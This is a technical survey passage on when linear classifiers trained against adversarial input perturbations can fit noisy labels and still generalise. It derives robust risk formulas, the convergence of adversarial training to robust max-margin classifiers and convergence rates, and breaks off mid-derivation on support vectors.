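# When linear classifiers trained against adversarial perturbations can fit noisy labels harmlessly

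## What does it mean for a robust classifier to overfit harmlessly?

Benign overfitting occurs when a predictor fits every example in a noisy training set, including the errors, and still predicts new data about as well as any predictor could. Experiments with large neural networks drew attention to it in the late 2010s, and theorists have since found it in models as simple as linear regression and linear classification. Adversarial training, a separate development, fits a classifier to the worst inputs an adversary could create by slightly shifting the training examples, so that small shifts at test time cause fewer errors.

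Chen, Cao and Gu (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, asked whether a linear classifier trained against adversarial perturbations can fit wrong labels and still come close to the best achievable error on both perturbed and unperturbed test inputs. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) credits them with starting this line of research. The question has to be stated carefully because "fits the training data" and "predicts well" each have an ordinary and a robust meaning.

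### The data and the classifier

Nearly all of the theory uses one model of the data. A fair coin decides the clean label ỹ, which is +1 or −1. The input is a vector of d numbers,

x = ỹμ + ξ,

where μ is a fixed vector, the signal, and ξ is random noise with mean zero, independent of ỹ. The inputs thus form two clouds centred at μ and −μ, and the signal strength ‖μ‖₂ is half the distance between the centres. Finally chance flips the label: the observed label y equals −ỹ with probability η, the noise rate, and ỹ otherwise, with η below one half. The learner sees n pairs (x, y) and never sees ỹ. Test examples come from the same process, flips included, so even someone who knew every clean label would disagree with a share η of the test labels. As Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, note, no classifier can have an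 error rate below η.

*Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime* (Chatterji and Long, 2021) sets up a broader version, which Chen and colleagues adopted with minor changes. In this version, the noise coordinates are independent and sub-Gaussian, meaning large values are at least as rare as under a Gaussian distribution. The label corruption may also depend on the input, as long as it changes the joint distribution of inputs and labels by at most η in total variation distance. The exact calculations below need the narrower version, with independent label flips and Gaussian noise of variance one in every coordinate.

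A linear classifier with weight vector w predicts the sign of the score w·x, so only the direction of w affects the prediction. The classifier has no intercept, which is natural here because the origin lies midway between the clouds. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, found that adding an intercept leaves the known sufficient conditions for benign overfitting asymptotically unchanged when the noise has the same variance in every direction. With unequal variances, his conditions can become stricter, though he notes that this may be an artefact of the proof.

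The margin of a training example is y(w·x)/‖w‖₂, its signed distance from the decision boundary, which is positive when the classifier's prediction matches the label. A classifier interpolates the training set if every margin is positive. The standard risk is the probability of misclassifying an unperturbed test example.

### Why fitting wrong labels ought to hurt

A linear classifier is overparameterised when it has more weights than training examples, d > n. If the n inputs are linearly independent, the equations w·x = y, one for each example, have a solution whatever the labels are. The classifier can fit the true labels, labels with a tenth of them flipped, or completely random labels. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the classifier has learned anything. Chatterji and Long point out that the classical error bounds, which hold for every data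 distribution, give no useful guarantee once d exceeds n. Bounds based on large margins don't obviously help either, since some of the labels are wrong.

A more direct worry is that the few examples with flipped labels could also dominate the training. Training usually minimises a convex loss, which grows quickly as an example falls further on the wrong side of the boundary. A classifier that gets the clean examples right by a wide margin puts the flipped ones far on the wrong side, where their loss is large.

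A classifier can fit noisy labels harmlessly in high dimension because independent noise vectors are nearly orthogonal. With variance one in every coordinate, a noise vector has squared length about d, while two independent ones have an inner product of typical size √d. If training adds a small multiple c of one flipped example's noise vector to w, the score of that example moves by about cd, enough to fit the wrong label, while the score of a fresh input moves by only about c√d. The classifier therefore memorises the wrong label along a direction that barely affects its scores on test inputs. Chatterji and Long compare these spare directions to the slack variables of an optimisation problem, which absorb violations that the other variables cannot. Whether n such corrections together still have little effect on test inputs depends on the sizes of n, d and ‖μ‖₂.

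Hashimoto and colleagues call overfitting benign when the classifier interpolates the training data with high probability and its risk converges to the lowest achievable. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, also require that no classifier in the class can bring the test error near zero. This excludes the case η = 0, where there are no wrong labels to memorise and a perfect fit is much less surprising.

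### The worst perturbation

Suppose an adversary can add a shift δ to each test input, provided that its p-norm, (Σ|δⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p), is at most the perturbation budget ε. The 2-norm is ordinary length, and the ∞-norm is the largest absolute coordinate. The robust risk is the probability that some allowed shift makes the classifier predict something other than the test label. It is never below the standard risk, because a shift of zero is always allowed.

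For a general classifier the search for the worst shift is a hard optimisation problem. For a linear one it has a closed form. The shift changes the score in favour of the label by y(w·δ), and Hölder's inequality gives

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The q-norm here is the dual norm. The adversary can attain the bound: for finite q, the shift with coordinates

δⱼ = −εy sign(wⱼ)|wⱼ|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^(q−1)

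has p-norm exactly ε and lowers the score by exactly ε‖w‖_q. Under a 2-norm budget this is a step of length ε straight towards the boundary. Under an ∞-norm budget every coordinate with a nonzero weight moves by ε. The worst shift depends on the label and the weights and not on the input, so the adversary can do full damage to every example of a class with a single fixed vector.

### Ordinary and robust interpolation

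The same calculation applied to the training set separates the two meanings of a perfect fit. Ordinary interpolation requires y(w·x) > 0 for every training example. Robust interpolation requires that the classifier give the recorded label, right or wrong, under every allowed shift, which by Hölder's inequality means

y(w·x) > ε‖w‖_q for every training example.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, rewrite this condition as a cap on the weights, requiring that some w with ‖w‖_q ≤ 1/ε achieve y(w·x) > 1 on all n examples. As the perturbation budget ε grows, the cap tightens until no linear classifier can satisfy both requirements. For 2-norm attacks, the condition is that every example's margin exceeds ε.

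Robust benign overfitting means that a classifier robustly interpolates noisy training data and also has a robust risk close to the best achievable, which is about η when the perturbation budget is well below the signal strength. Neither property implies the other, because training and test points lie at different distances from the boundary, since the classifier was fitted to the noise vectors of the training points only.

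Wang and colleagues call the claim of Chen and colleagues questionable because they never show that the robust training error is small. This is true of their theorems, which bound only the two test risks, but the gap looks fixable. Chen and colleagues assume that ε is no larger than the maximum p-norm margin with which a linear classifier can separate the training data. If ε is strictly smaller, a robust interpolator exists, and adversarial training by gradient descent converges in direction to one.

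Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, gave reasons to doubt that robust benign overfitting could happen at all. They prove that label noise can make every interpolating classifier vulnerable. Suppose that a share c₁ of the inputs falls in a finite collection of balls of radius ρ, each containing a single class and none too unlikely to be sampled. With a large enough sample, every ball holds a mislabelled training example, so each input in the balls has a mislabelled neighbour within 2ρ. An adversary with budget 2ρ can move the input there, so the robust risk (which they measure against clean labels) is at least c₁. They also found that adversarially trained networks did not fit some of the mislabelled images in MNIST and CIFAR-10.

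Their theorem is weak in the overparameterised Gaussian model because it depends on close neighbours. Two independent inputs lie about √(2d) apart or further, so a test input has no mislabelled training example within the perturbation budget unless that budget is of order √d. The theorem of Chatterji and Long requires d to be at least a large multiple of n‖μ‖₂², so such budgets far exceed the signal strength.

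Overfitting that is harmless to standard risk can still harm adversarial risk. For linear regression, *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that the adversarial risk of the interpolating estimator can diverge while its standard risk goes to zero. A classifier's risk cannot exceed one, but a similar gap between the two risks is possible, and for Gaussian noise an exact formula determines where it occurs.

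### The exact robust risk

The two numbers that matter here are a linear classifier's alignment with the signal, a = μ·w/‖w‖₂, and the ratio r = ‖w‖_q/‖w‖₂. Multiplying the adversary's budget by r gives the most the adversary can lower a normalised score.

Take a test point with a correct label. Its normalised score in favour of that label is a + z, where z is a standard normal variable, because the projection of ξ on any unit vector has variance one. The adversary lowers the score by εr. The classifier errs when a + z < εr, which has probability Φ(εr − a), with Φ the standard normal distribution function. On a test point with a flipped label the score in favour of the label is −(a + z). After the attack it is negative when z > −(a + εr), which has probability Φ(εr + a). Weighting the two cases by their frequencies gives

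robust risk = (1−η)Φ(εr − a) + ηΦ(εr + a).

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi state the case η = 0 for general noise covariance, as do Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*.

The term (1−η)Φ(εr − a) is the damage on correctly labelled points. It is small when a exceeds εr by a few units and reaches half its maximum at the tolerated budget, ε* = a/r, where the adversary can flip the classifier's predictions on half of the correctly labelled test points.

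The term ηΦ(εr + a) counts disagreements with flipped test labels. For a well-aligned classifier, it is close to η even without an attack, because such a classifier predicts the clean label. The adversary can add only a little to the term, by pushing back the flipped points that noise had moved across the boundary.

Without an adversary the formula reduces to η + (1−2η)Φ(−a), so with η fixed below one half the standard risk tends to η exactly when the alignment grows without bound. With an adversary, εr + a is at least a − εr, and therefore

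robust risk ≥ η + (1−2η)Φ(εr − a).

The robust risk therefore tends to η exactly when a − εr grows without bound. If instead εr − a grows without bound while a stays non-negative, both values of Φ tend to one, and so does the robust risk. A constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, has a robust risk of one half because no shift can change its output. A classifier can thus have nearly optimal standard risk but a higher robust risk than a constant classifier.

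For sub-Gaussian noise there is no exact formula, but Chen and colleagues give an upper bound that depends on the same difference. When a exceeds εr, the robust risk is at most η + exp(−c(a − εr)²) for a constant c. The analysis of a trained classifier therefore has to show that a is large and εr is not.

### What the best classifier can withstand

For 2-norm attacks the dual norm is again the 2-norm, so r = 1 for every w and only the alignment matters. Its largest possible value is ‖μ‖₂, attained when w points along μ. That direction minimises the robust risk among linear classifiers without an intercept, and its tolerated budget equals the signal strength. (For other norms r varies with w, and the best direction need not be μ.)

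Nonlinear classifiers face the same limit. Theorem 3.2 of Wang and colleagues gives a lower bound on the robust risk of any classifier under 2-norm attacks and independent label flips. Suppose first that ε ≥ ‖μ‖₂, and fix a noise vector ξ. The inputs μ + ξ and −μ + ξ are equally likely and belong to opposite classes, but both lie within ε of the point ξ. Whatever label the classifier gives to ξ, the adversary can move the input of the opposite class there and cause an error. So the probability A that the adversary can make the classifier disagree with the clean label is at least one half.

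Flipped labels do not rescue the classifier. On a flipped test point it avoids an error only if it contradicts the clean label everywhere within the adversary's reach, and the probability of that is at most A. The robust risk is therefore at least

(1−η)A + η(1−A) = η + (1−2η)A,

which is at least one half.

For smaller budgets, the proof pairs μ + ξ with −μ + ξ + v, where v = 2(1 − ε/‖μ‖₂)μ. The point halfway between them is at distance ε from each. Their noise vectors, ξ and ξ + v, now differ in probability density, so the bound depends on how much the noise density overlaps with a copy of itself shifted by v. For Gaussian noise, the bound is η + ½(1−2η)Φ(ε − ‖μ‖₂).

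An argument from Dan and colleagues removes the factor of one half. Suppose the adversary moves every positive input by ε towards the negative centre, and every negative input by the opposite shift. The result is an ordinary two-cloud problem with signal strength ‖μ‖₂ − ε, where every classifier errs on clean labels with probability at least Φ(ε − ‖μ‖₂). Substituting this value for A gives η + (1−2η)Φ(ε − ‖μ‖₂).

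The table evaluates the formulas for 2-norm attacks with ‖μ‖₂ = 5 and η = 0.1. The last column is the sharper bound.

| Budget ε | Robust risk, w along μ (a = 5) | Robust risk, alignment a = 3 | Lower bound for every classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.243 | 0.101 |
| 3 | 0.120 | 0.550 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 0.243 | 0.857 | 0.227 |
| 5 | 0.550 | 0.980 | 0.500 |

Up to a budget of 4, the direction μ does nearly as well as any classifier can. At 5 it does worse than a constant guess, because the adversary makes it misclassify half of the correctly labelled points and its predictions also differ from nearly all the flipped labels.

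The direction μ is only a benchmark, however, because it does not overfit. With a signal this strong, it misclassifies almost every flipped training example. A classifier that interpolates must also have components along the training noise, which lengthen w but add little alignment. If alignment falls from 5 to 3, the standard risk rises by a tenth of a percentage point, so the overfitting would look harmless in tests on clean inputs. Under a budget of 3, the same drop in alignment raises the robust risk from 0.120 to 0.550.

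## Which classifier does adversarial training converge to?

When d exceeds n and the perturbation budget is small enough, many linear classifiers robustly interpolate the training set. They vary widely in how well they align with the signal, so the robust risk after training depends on which one the algorithm finds. When gradient descent starts from zero weights, the weights grow without bound and their direction approaches that of the robust max-margin classifier.

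### The training algorithm

Chen and colleagues use an algorithm that Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, had already analysed. It starts at w = 0 and repeats two steps:

1. For every training example, find the allowed shift that raises the loss most under the current weights.
2. Add these shifts to the inputs and take one gradient step on the loss at the shifted points, treating the shifts as constants.

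The loss of a single example is exp(−y(w·x)), the exponential loss. Step 1 needs no search, because the worst shift has a closed form and lowers y(w·x) by ε‖w‖_q for every example. The loss at the shifted points is therefore

L(w) = Σᵢ exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + ε‖w‖_q) = exp(ε‖w‖_q) · Σᵢ exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ)).

The second form is the ordinary training loss times a factor that grows with the dual norm of the weights.

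Treating the shifts as constants in step 2 loses nothing. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, justify it with Danskin's theorem: the gradient of a maximum over shifts equals the gradient at the maximising shift, wherever that shift is unique. The two steps together are thus gradient descent on L. With step size h, and with ℓᵢ for the i-th term of L, the update is

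w ← w + h Σᵢ ℓᵢ (yᵢxᵢ − εg), where g is the gradient of ‖w‖_q.

The signed input is yᵢxᵢ, the input multiplied by its label. Each update moves w towards the signed inputs, most strongly towards those with the largest loss, and also subtracts a positive multiple of g. Under 2-norm attacks, g is w/‖w‖₂, so the subtraction shrinks all weights by the same proportion. Under maximum-norm attacks, g is the vector of signs of the weights, so the subtraction moves every nonzero weight towards zero by the same amount. At w = 0 the norm has no gradient, but every score is zero whatever the perturbation, so the first update uses the unperturbed inputs.

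### Why the budget must stay below the training margin

Let γ_p be the largest value of minᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ) over all w with ‖w‖_q = 1. This is the training margin in the p-norm, the greatest p-norm distance that a linear boundary through the origin can keep from all the training points while classifying them as labelled. Li and colleagues prove that the loss behaves differently depending on whether the perturbation size is below or above γ_p.

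If ε < γ_p, multiplying the w that attains the margin by k > 0 makes every exponent in L at most −k(γ_p − ε), so the loss tends to zero as k grows. Exponentials are positive, so no finite w makes the loss exactly zero, and gradient descent can drive it towards zero only by letting the weights grow without bound.

If ε > γ_p, then for every w some example has yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≤ γ_p‖w‖_q, so the loss is at least exp((ε − γ_p)‖w‖_q), which grows without bound as the weights grow. The loss therefore has a finite minimiser, and Li and colleagues show that this minimiser also solves an ordinary training problem with an explicit penalty on ‖w‖_q. No linear classifier can robustly interpolate the data in this case, so robust benign overfitting cannot occur. Robust interpolation is also impossible when ε = γ_p, because the same inequality keeps the loss at 1 or above.

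For 2-norm attacks in the overparameterised Gaussian model, the restriction matters little. The margin γ₂ equals the distance from the origin to the nearest weighted average of the signed inputs. Because the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, no weighted average of n of them is much shorter than √(d/n). When d is at least a large multiple of n‖μ‖₂², as in Chatterji and Long's theorem, this length exceeds the signal strength. The training margin is then larger than any 2-norm budget that a classifier could withstand at test time.

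### The robust max-margin classifier

For a budget below γ_p only the direction of the weights can converge. Its limit is the unit vector

u(ε) = the maximiser of minᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖_q over all w with ‖w‖₂ = 1.

This is the robust max-margin classifier, the unit-length weight vector whose smallest score on worst-case perturbed training points is largest. Its smallest such score, m(ε), is positive exactly when ε < γ_p. When ε ≥ γ_p, no weight vector has a positive smallest score, and the argument below for convergence no longer applies.

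An equivalent problem is to minimise ‖w‖₂² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 + ε‖w‖_q for every example. At ε = 0 this is the ordinary hard-margin support vector machine. The objective is strictly convex and the constraints are convex, so for any feasible budget ε the problem has exactly one solution, which points along u(ε).

In the definition, the q-norm comes from the attack, and the 2-norm comes from gradient descent, which moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of Euclidean length.

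Li and colleagues' proof that training converges to u(ε) relies on the inequality ‖∇L‖₂ ≥ m(ε)L. By the definition of u(ε), every signed input, after any allowed shift, has an inner product of at least m(ε) with u(ε). The negative gradient −∇L is a sum of such vectors with weights ℓᵢ, so its inner product with u(ε) is at least m(ε)L, which implies the inequality.

A small step of size h moves the weights a distance h‖∇L‖₂ and lowers the loss by about h‖∇L‖₂², which is at least the fraction m(ε)·h‖∇L‖₂ of its current value. So log L falls by at least about m(ε) per unit of distance, and the total distance is at least ‖w‖₂. Each example's loss is at most L, so its worst-case score is at least m(ε)‖w‖₂ minus a constant. When we divide by ‖w‖₂, the constant vanishes as the weights grow, and the smallest normalised worst-case score tends to m(ε). Only u(ε) attains that value, so the direction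 of the weights must approach u(ε).

This argument does not require clean labels. It applies equally to examples with flipped labels, so the limiting classifier also fits those with a margin.

### Under 2-norm attacks the limit is the ordinary max-margin classifier

When p = 2, the penalty is the same for every unit vector:

minᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖₂ = minᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε.

Subtracting a constant does not change the maximiser, so u(ε) = u(0) for every ε < γ₂. Ordinary gradient descent also converges to u(0). *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) studies which loss functions produce this convergence; the exponential and logistic losses both do. *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Lv and Zhu, 2022) finds a similar result for adversarially trained deep linear networks, which compute a linear function by multiplying several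 weight matrices. The product of these matrices converges in direction to the max-margin solution for the original data.

In the limit, adversarial training against 2-norm attacks gives no more robustness than ordinary training. The two classifiers agree on every input, so they have the same standard risk and the same robust risk at every test budget. The budget used in training does not affect the limiting classifier's predictions. Whether robust benign overfitting occurs under 2-norm attacks therefore depends on how robust the ordinary max-margin classifier is.

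*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the 2019 preprint, describes this classifier as already the most robust against 2-norm perturbations. This is true for perturbations to the training points, but the most robust direction on test points is still μ.

### Under other attacks the limit depends on the budget

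For other norms, ‖w‖_q varies over the unit vectors, and the penalty favours directions where ‖w‖_q is small. Under maximum-norm attacks, the dual norm is the 1-norm, which among unit vectors is smallest for those with a single nonzero coordinate. As the budget rises from zero towards γ_p, the limit moves from the ordinary max-margin classifier to the one with the largest p-norm margin.

For example, let the inputs (2, 1) and (2, 2) have the label +1, and let (−4, 0) have the label −1. Multiplying each input by its label gives the signed inputs (2, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 0). Their weighted average nearest the origin is (2, 1), so the ordinary max-margin classifier points in the direction of the unit vector (0.894, 0.447). Its scores on the three examples are 2.24, 2.68 and 3.58. A 2-norm attack with budget ε lowers all three scores by ε, so adversarial training converges to the same direction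 for every ε below 2.24.

A maximum-norm attack lowers each score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂|). For non-negative weights, the worst-case score on (2, 1) is

2w₁ + w₂ − ε(w₁ + w₂) = (2 − ε)w₁ + (1 − ε)w₂.

Among unit vectors, this is largest when w points along (2 − ε, 1 − ε), as long as ε is at most 1. The other two examples have higher scores in that direction, so they don't affect the result. When ε exceeds 1, the attack can subtract more than the second coordinate of (2, 1), so the best w gives that coordinate no weight. This is an example of soft-thresholding, which subtracts ε from the size of each coordinate and sets any negative result to zero. The limit is then (1, 0) for every ε up to the maximum-norm training margin, which is 2.

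The table compares the two limits when the attack is bounded in the maximum norm.

| Maximum-norm budget ε | Limit of training against this attack | Its smallest worst-case score | Smallest worst-case score of the ordinary max-margin classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.894, 0.447) | 2.236 | 2.236 |
| 0.5 | (0.949, 0.316) | 1.581 | 1.565 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.000 | 0.894 |
| 1.5 | (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.224 |
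| 1.8 | (1, 0) | 0.200 | −0.179 |

At a budget of 0.5, adversarial training converges to neither the ordinary max-margin classifier nor (1, 0), the classifier with the largest maximum-norm margin. Li and colleagues use a similar example to show that training against a p-norm attack does not always lead to the classifier with the largest p-norm margin. At a budget of 1.8, the ordinary max-margin classifier no longer robustly interpolates the data, but adversarial training finds a classifier that does.

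The limit doesn't always move. Adding a fourth point, (1, 2), with the label +1 makes the signed inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) equally close to the boundary, and the limit is then the diagonal direction (0.707, 0.707) under both attacks and at every feasible budget. The attack lowers both scores by the same amount, so scores that are equal after the attack were also equal before it, and in two dimensions that equality fixes the direction. In general, the norm of the attack makes no difference as long as the support vectors, the examples nearest the boundary, stay the same and span the whole space. They cannot span it when there are fewer examples than dimensions, so in the overparameterised setting the limit for other norms can move with the budget, and usually does.

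### How long the convergence takes

A theorem about the limit matters in practice only if training gets close to it. Training reaches robust interpolation fairly quickly. Charles and colleagues prove that the average robust loss falls roughly as (ln t)²/t over t steps, assuming logistic loss, 2-norm attacks with ε < γ₂, inputs of length at most one and small enough steps. Once this average is below (ln 2)/n, every example has a robust loss below ln 2 and therefore a margin of at least ε. With a constant step size, this takes a number of steps polynomial in n and 1/(γ₂ − ε). The theorem guarantees a margin of ε, not γ₂, and does not identify the limiting direction.

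Ordinary gradient descent can take much longer to reach the same margin. Charles and colleagues consider a single example at (1, 0) with the label +1 and starting weights (0, c). The second weight is useless but never changes, because the gradient has no component along it. The first weight grows only like ln t. To reach a margin of ε, it must grow to cε/√(1 − ε²), which takes a number of steps roughly exponential in that quantity. (The exponent in their theorem, c/(1 − ε), is too large. With c = 1, ε = 0.5 and a step size of one, the margin already exceeds 0.5 after two steps.) Adversarial training is faster in this example because its penalty shrinks the useless weight.

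This speed depends on the gradient steps. Charles and colleagues show that if the learner instead replaces the classifier in each round with an arbitrary one that fits the training data and all adversarial examples so far, then in the worst case the margin stays small for a number of rounds exponential in d.

Adversarial training takes far longer to converge to the limiting direction than to robustly interpolate the training data. For exponential loss and p-norm attacks with ε < γ_p, Li and colleagues prove that one minus the cosine of the angle between w and u(ε) is at most of order (log n)/(log t). Chen and colleagues include this rate in their risk bounds as an error term that vanishes as t grows. Li and colleagues' theorem requires very small steps, though. Feng and Paudice (2026) point out in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* that the largest step size it permits shrinks exponentially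 with √d.

Feng and Paudice remove that restriction for logistic loss and maximum-norm attacks. With any constant step size, the distance between w/‖w‖₂ and u(ε) is at most of order (ln ln t)/(ln t), whereas Li and colleagues' rate amounts to 1/√(ln t). Feng and Paudice also show that the new rate cannot be improved in general, using the first two points in the plane above with all coordinates and the budget of 1 divided by four. At that budget, the penalty exactly cancels the effect of (2, 1) on the second weight. Only (2, 2) then increases the second weight, which grows like ln ln t while the first grows like ln t. The ratio (ln ln t)/(ln t) puts the distance from the limit at about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.15 after a billion.

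For 2-norm attacks, Li and colleagues give a much faster rate for one minus the cosine, about 1/√t instead of 1/(log t). It holds for a run of fixed length t, with the budget ε chosen so that γ₂ − ε is of order √((log t)/t). The factor exp(ε‖w‖₂) in the loss then offsets most of the decline in the gradient, much as a growing step size would. Li and colleagues note that Nacson and colleagues obtained a similar rate without an adversary, using normalised gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its size.

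The fast rate is of little use for benign overfitting. Its proof assumes that the support vectors span the whole space, which is impossible when d exceeds n. Restricting the proof to the span of the training inputs, which gradient descent never leaves, fixes this for 2-norm attacks. But the required number of steps contains a factor n^(1/β), where β measures how strongly the support vectors resist a deviation from the limit. For n nearly orthogonal inputs of length one, β is about 1/n, so the factor is about nⁿ.

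High dimension causes a further difficulty under maximum-norm attacks. Feng and Paudice prove that for any budget ε below 2 and any sufficiently large number of steps t, there is a training set on which the robust loss after t steps is still above a constant that depends only on ε, whatever the step size. The set contains a single example, with one large coordinate and 16t⁴ tiny ones. The weights on the tiny coordinates keep overshooting zero, and their combined penalty outweighs the progress on the large coordinate. On any fixed training set, the loss does go to zero at a rate of about 1/t. But benign overfitting concerns what happens as the dimension d grows, and no fixed number of steps is enough for every d.

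## When does the max-margin classifier overfit harmlessly with no adversary?

Under 2-norm attacks, adversarial training converges to the ordinary max-margin classifier, so its standard and adversarial risks both depend on its alignment a with the signal. For Gaussian noise of variance one, its standard risk is η + (1−2η)Φ(−a), so overfitting is harmless without an adversary when a is large. If the training noise vectors are exactly orthogonal, a can be computed in a few lines of algebra. Several theorems published since 2020 show that real noise is close enough to orthogonal for this value of a to hold up to constants.

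### Why the noise vectors barely interfere

A classifier can fit a mislabeled example along that example's noise vector because independent noise vectors are nearly orthogonal in high dimension. If two such vectors each have 40,000 coordinates of variance one, the angle between them is typically within a third of a degree of 90 degrees.

Training depends on the combined effect of all n examples. Suppose the classifier contains an equal multiple of every training noise vector. Up to that multiple, an example's own vector contributes d to its score, and the other vectors contribute n − 1 terms of size √d with random signs. Those n − 1 terms add up to about √(nd), which is small compared with d once d is much larger than n. If their signs all agreed, they would add up to about n√d, and d would have to exceed n² for the example's own contribution to be larger. Chatterji and Long guard against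 this worst case by adding up absolute values, so they assume that d is at least of order n² log n. They suspect that a smaller dimension would be enough.

The classifier contains no multiple of a new test point's noise vector, so that noise adds only a small sum of random terms to the point's score.

### The classifier under exact orthogonality

Let T be the total noise variance, which equals d when every coordinate has variance one. As an idealisation, suppose that the n noise vectors are exactly orthogonal to each other and to μ, that each has squared length T, and that exactly ηn labels are flipped. Let cᵢ be +1 if example i has its correct label and −1 if not. The signed input is then yᵢxᵢ = cᵢμ + yᵢξᵢ.

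The max-margin classifier points along the shortest w with yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example. Consider first the shortest w for which all these scores equal 1, the minimum-norm interpolator. It lies in the span of the inputs, so w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ for some coefficients αᵢ. Write s = w·μ for the score of μ. Because of the orthogonality, example i has the score

cᵢs + αᵢT = 1, which gives αᵢ = (1 − cᵢs)/T.

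Taking the inner product of w with μ gives a second equation,

s = ‖μ‖₂² Σ cᵢαᵢ = (‖μ‖₂²/T) Σ (cᵢ − s) = ρ(1 − 2η − s),

where ρ = n‖μ‖₂²/T is the pooled signal-to-noise ratio. Its solution is

s = (1−2η)ρ/(1+ρ).

Since s lies between 0 and 1, every αᵢ is positive. So if a vector u satisfies yᵢ(u·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i, then w·u = Σ αᵢyᵢ(u·xᵢ) ≥ Σ αᵢ = ‖w‖₂², and hence ‖u‖₂ ≥ ‖w‖₂. No vector that satisfies these constraints is shorter than w, so the minimum-norm interpolator is the max-margin classifier, and every training point is a support vector.

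The same sum gives the length of w, since ‖w‖₂² = Σ αᵢ = (n/T)(1 − (1−2η)s). The margin γ is 1/‖w‖₂:

γ = √(T/n) / √(1 − (1−2η)²ρ/(1+ρ)).

The alignment is the score of μ divided by the length of w, so a = sγ. It is easiest to read in the form

1/a² = [ T/(n‖μ‖₂⁴) + (1 + 4η(1−η))/‖μ‖₂² + 4η(1−η)n/T ] / (1−2η)².

All three terms have to be small for the overfitting to be harmless.

For example, let n = 100, d = T = 40,000, ‖μ‖₂ = 10 and η = 0.1. Then ρ = 0.25 and s = 0.16. A correctly labelled training example gets 0.16 of its score from the signal and 0.84 from its own noise vector. A flipped one gets −0.16 from the signal and 1.16 from its noise vector. A fresh, correctly labelled test point scores 0.16 on average, far below the training points' score of 1, but the random part of its score has a standard deviation of only 0.047. The alignment is the average score divided by this standard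 deviation, or 3.4, and the standard risk is 0.1002, compared with a best possible risk of about 0.1.

The inputs of the positive class lie near a sphere of radius 200 around μ. The boundary passes only 3.4 from the sphere's centre but cuts off just 0.03% of its area, whereas in low dimensions it would cut off nearly half. Hashimoto and colleagues explain this by the standard fact that, in high dimensions, almost all of the area of such a sphere lies within a few units of any plane through its centre. The classifier also need not point in nearly the same direction as μ. In this example the angle between them is 70 degrees.

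The margin, by contrast, is a poor predictor of test error. With no signal, the formula gives γ = 20 and a = 0, and the classifier does no better than chance. At ‖μ‖₂ = 10, the margin is only slightly larger, at 21.4. In *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020) evaluated two textbook error bounds for max-margin classifiers, one of them based on the margin, on data with clean labels. In settings where they proved that the true error tends to zero as d/n grows, neither bound does.

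### The cost of fitting the wrong labels

A natural comparison is the averaging classifier, w = Σ yᵢxᵢ, which makes no attempt to fit individual examples. Under exact orthogonality its alignment satisfies

1/a² = 1/‖μ‖₂² + T/((1−2η)²n‖μ‖₂⁴).

The table gives both alignments for n = 100 and d = 40,000.

| Signal strength | ρ | Max-margin, no flips | Max-margin, η = 0.1 | Averaging, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
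| 5 | 0.0625 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 1 | 14.1 | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 4 | 35.8 | 18.3 | 33.9 |
| 100 | 25 | 98.1 | 24.8 | 97.0 |

For weak signals the two classifiers are almost equally good because averaging overfits too. The averaging classifier gives a flipped example the score T − (1−2η)n‖μ‖₂², which is positive whenever ρ < 1/(1−2η). In the first three rows it fits every wrong label, although it isn't designed to. The alignment in the first row is poor because there are too few examples for so weak a signal, and a classifier that ignored the wrong labels would have the same problem.

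For strong signals, the two classifiers' alignments differ greatly. The averaging classifier no longer fits the flipped examples and its alignment approaches the signal strength, while the max-margin classifier must fit them and its alignment levels off. The lower alignment barely affects the error on unperturbed test points, because an alignment of 18 already makes the standard risk equal to η to many decimal places.

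### When is every example a support vector?

The minimum-norm interpolator has an explicit formula, w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, where the rows of X are the inputs and y is the vector of labels. The max-margin classifier generally has no explicit formula, so most of the sharper proofs begin by showing that the two coincide, which happens when all the coefficients αᵢ are positive.

The main threat comes from the inner products ξᵢ·μ, which the idealisation sets to zero. For noise of variance one they have standard deviation ‖μ‖₂. If we keep them but still treat the noise vectors as orthogonal to each other, αᵢT changes from 1 − cᵢs to roughly 1 − cᵢs − szᵢ/‖μ‖₂, with zᵢ a standard normal variable. The largest of n such variables is about √(2 log n). A correctly labelled example is sure to remain a support vector only if

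1 − s > s√(2 log n)/‖μ‖₂.

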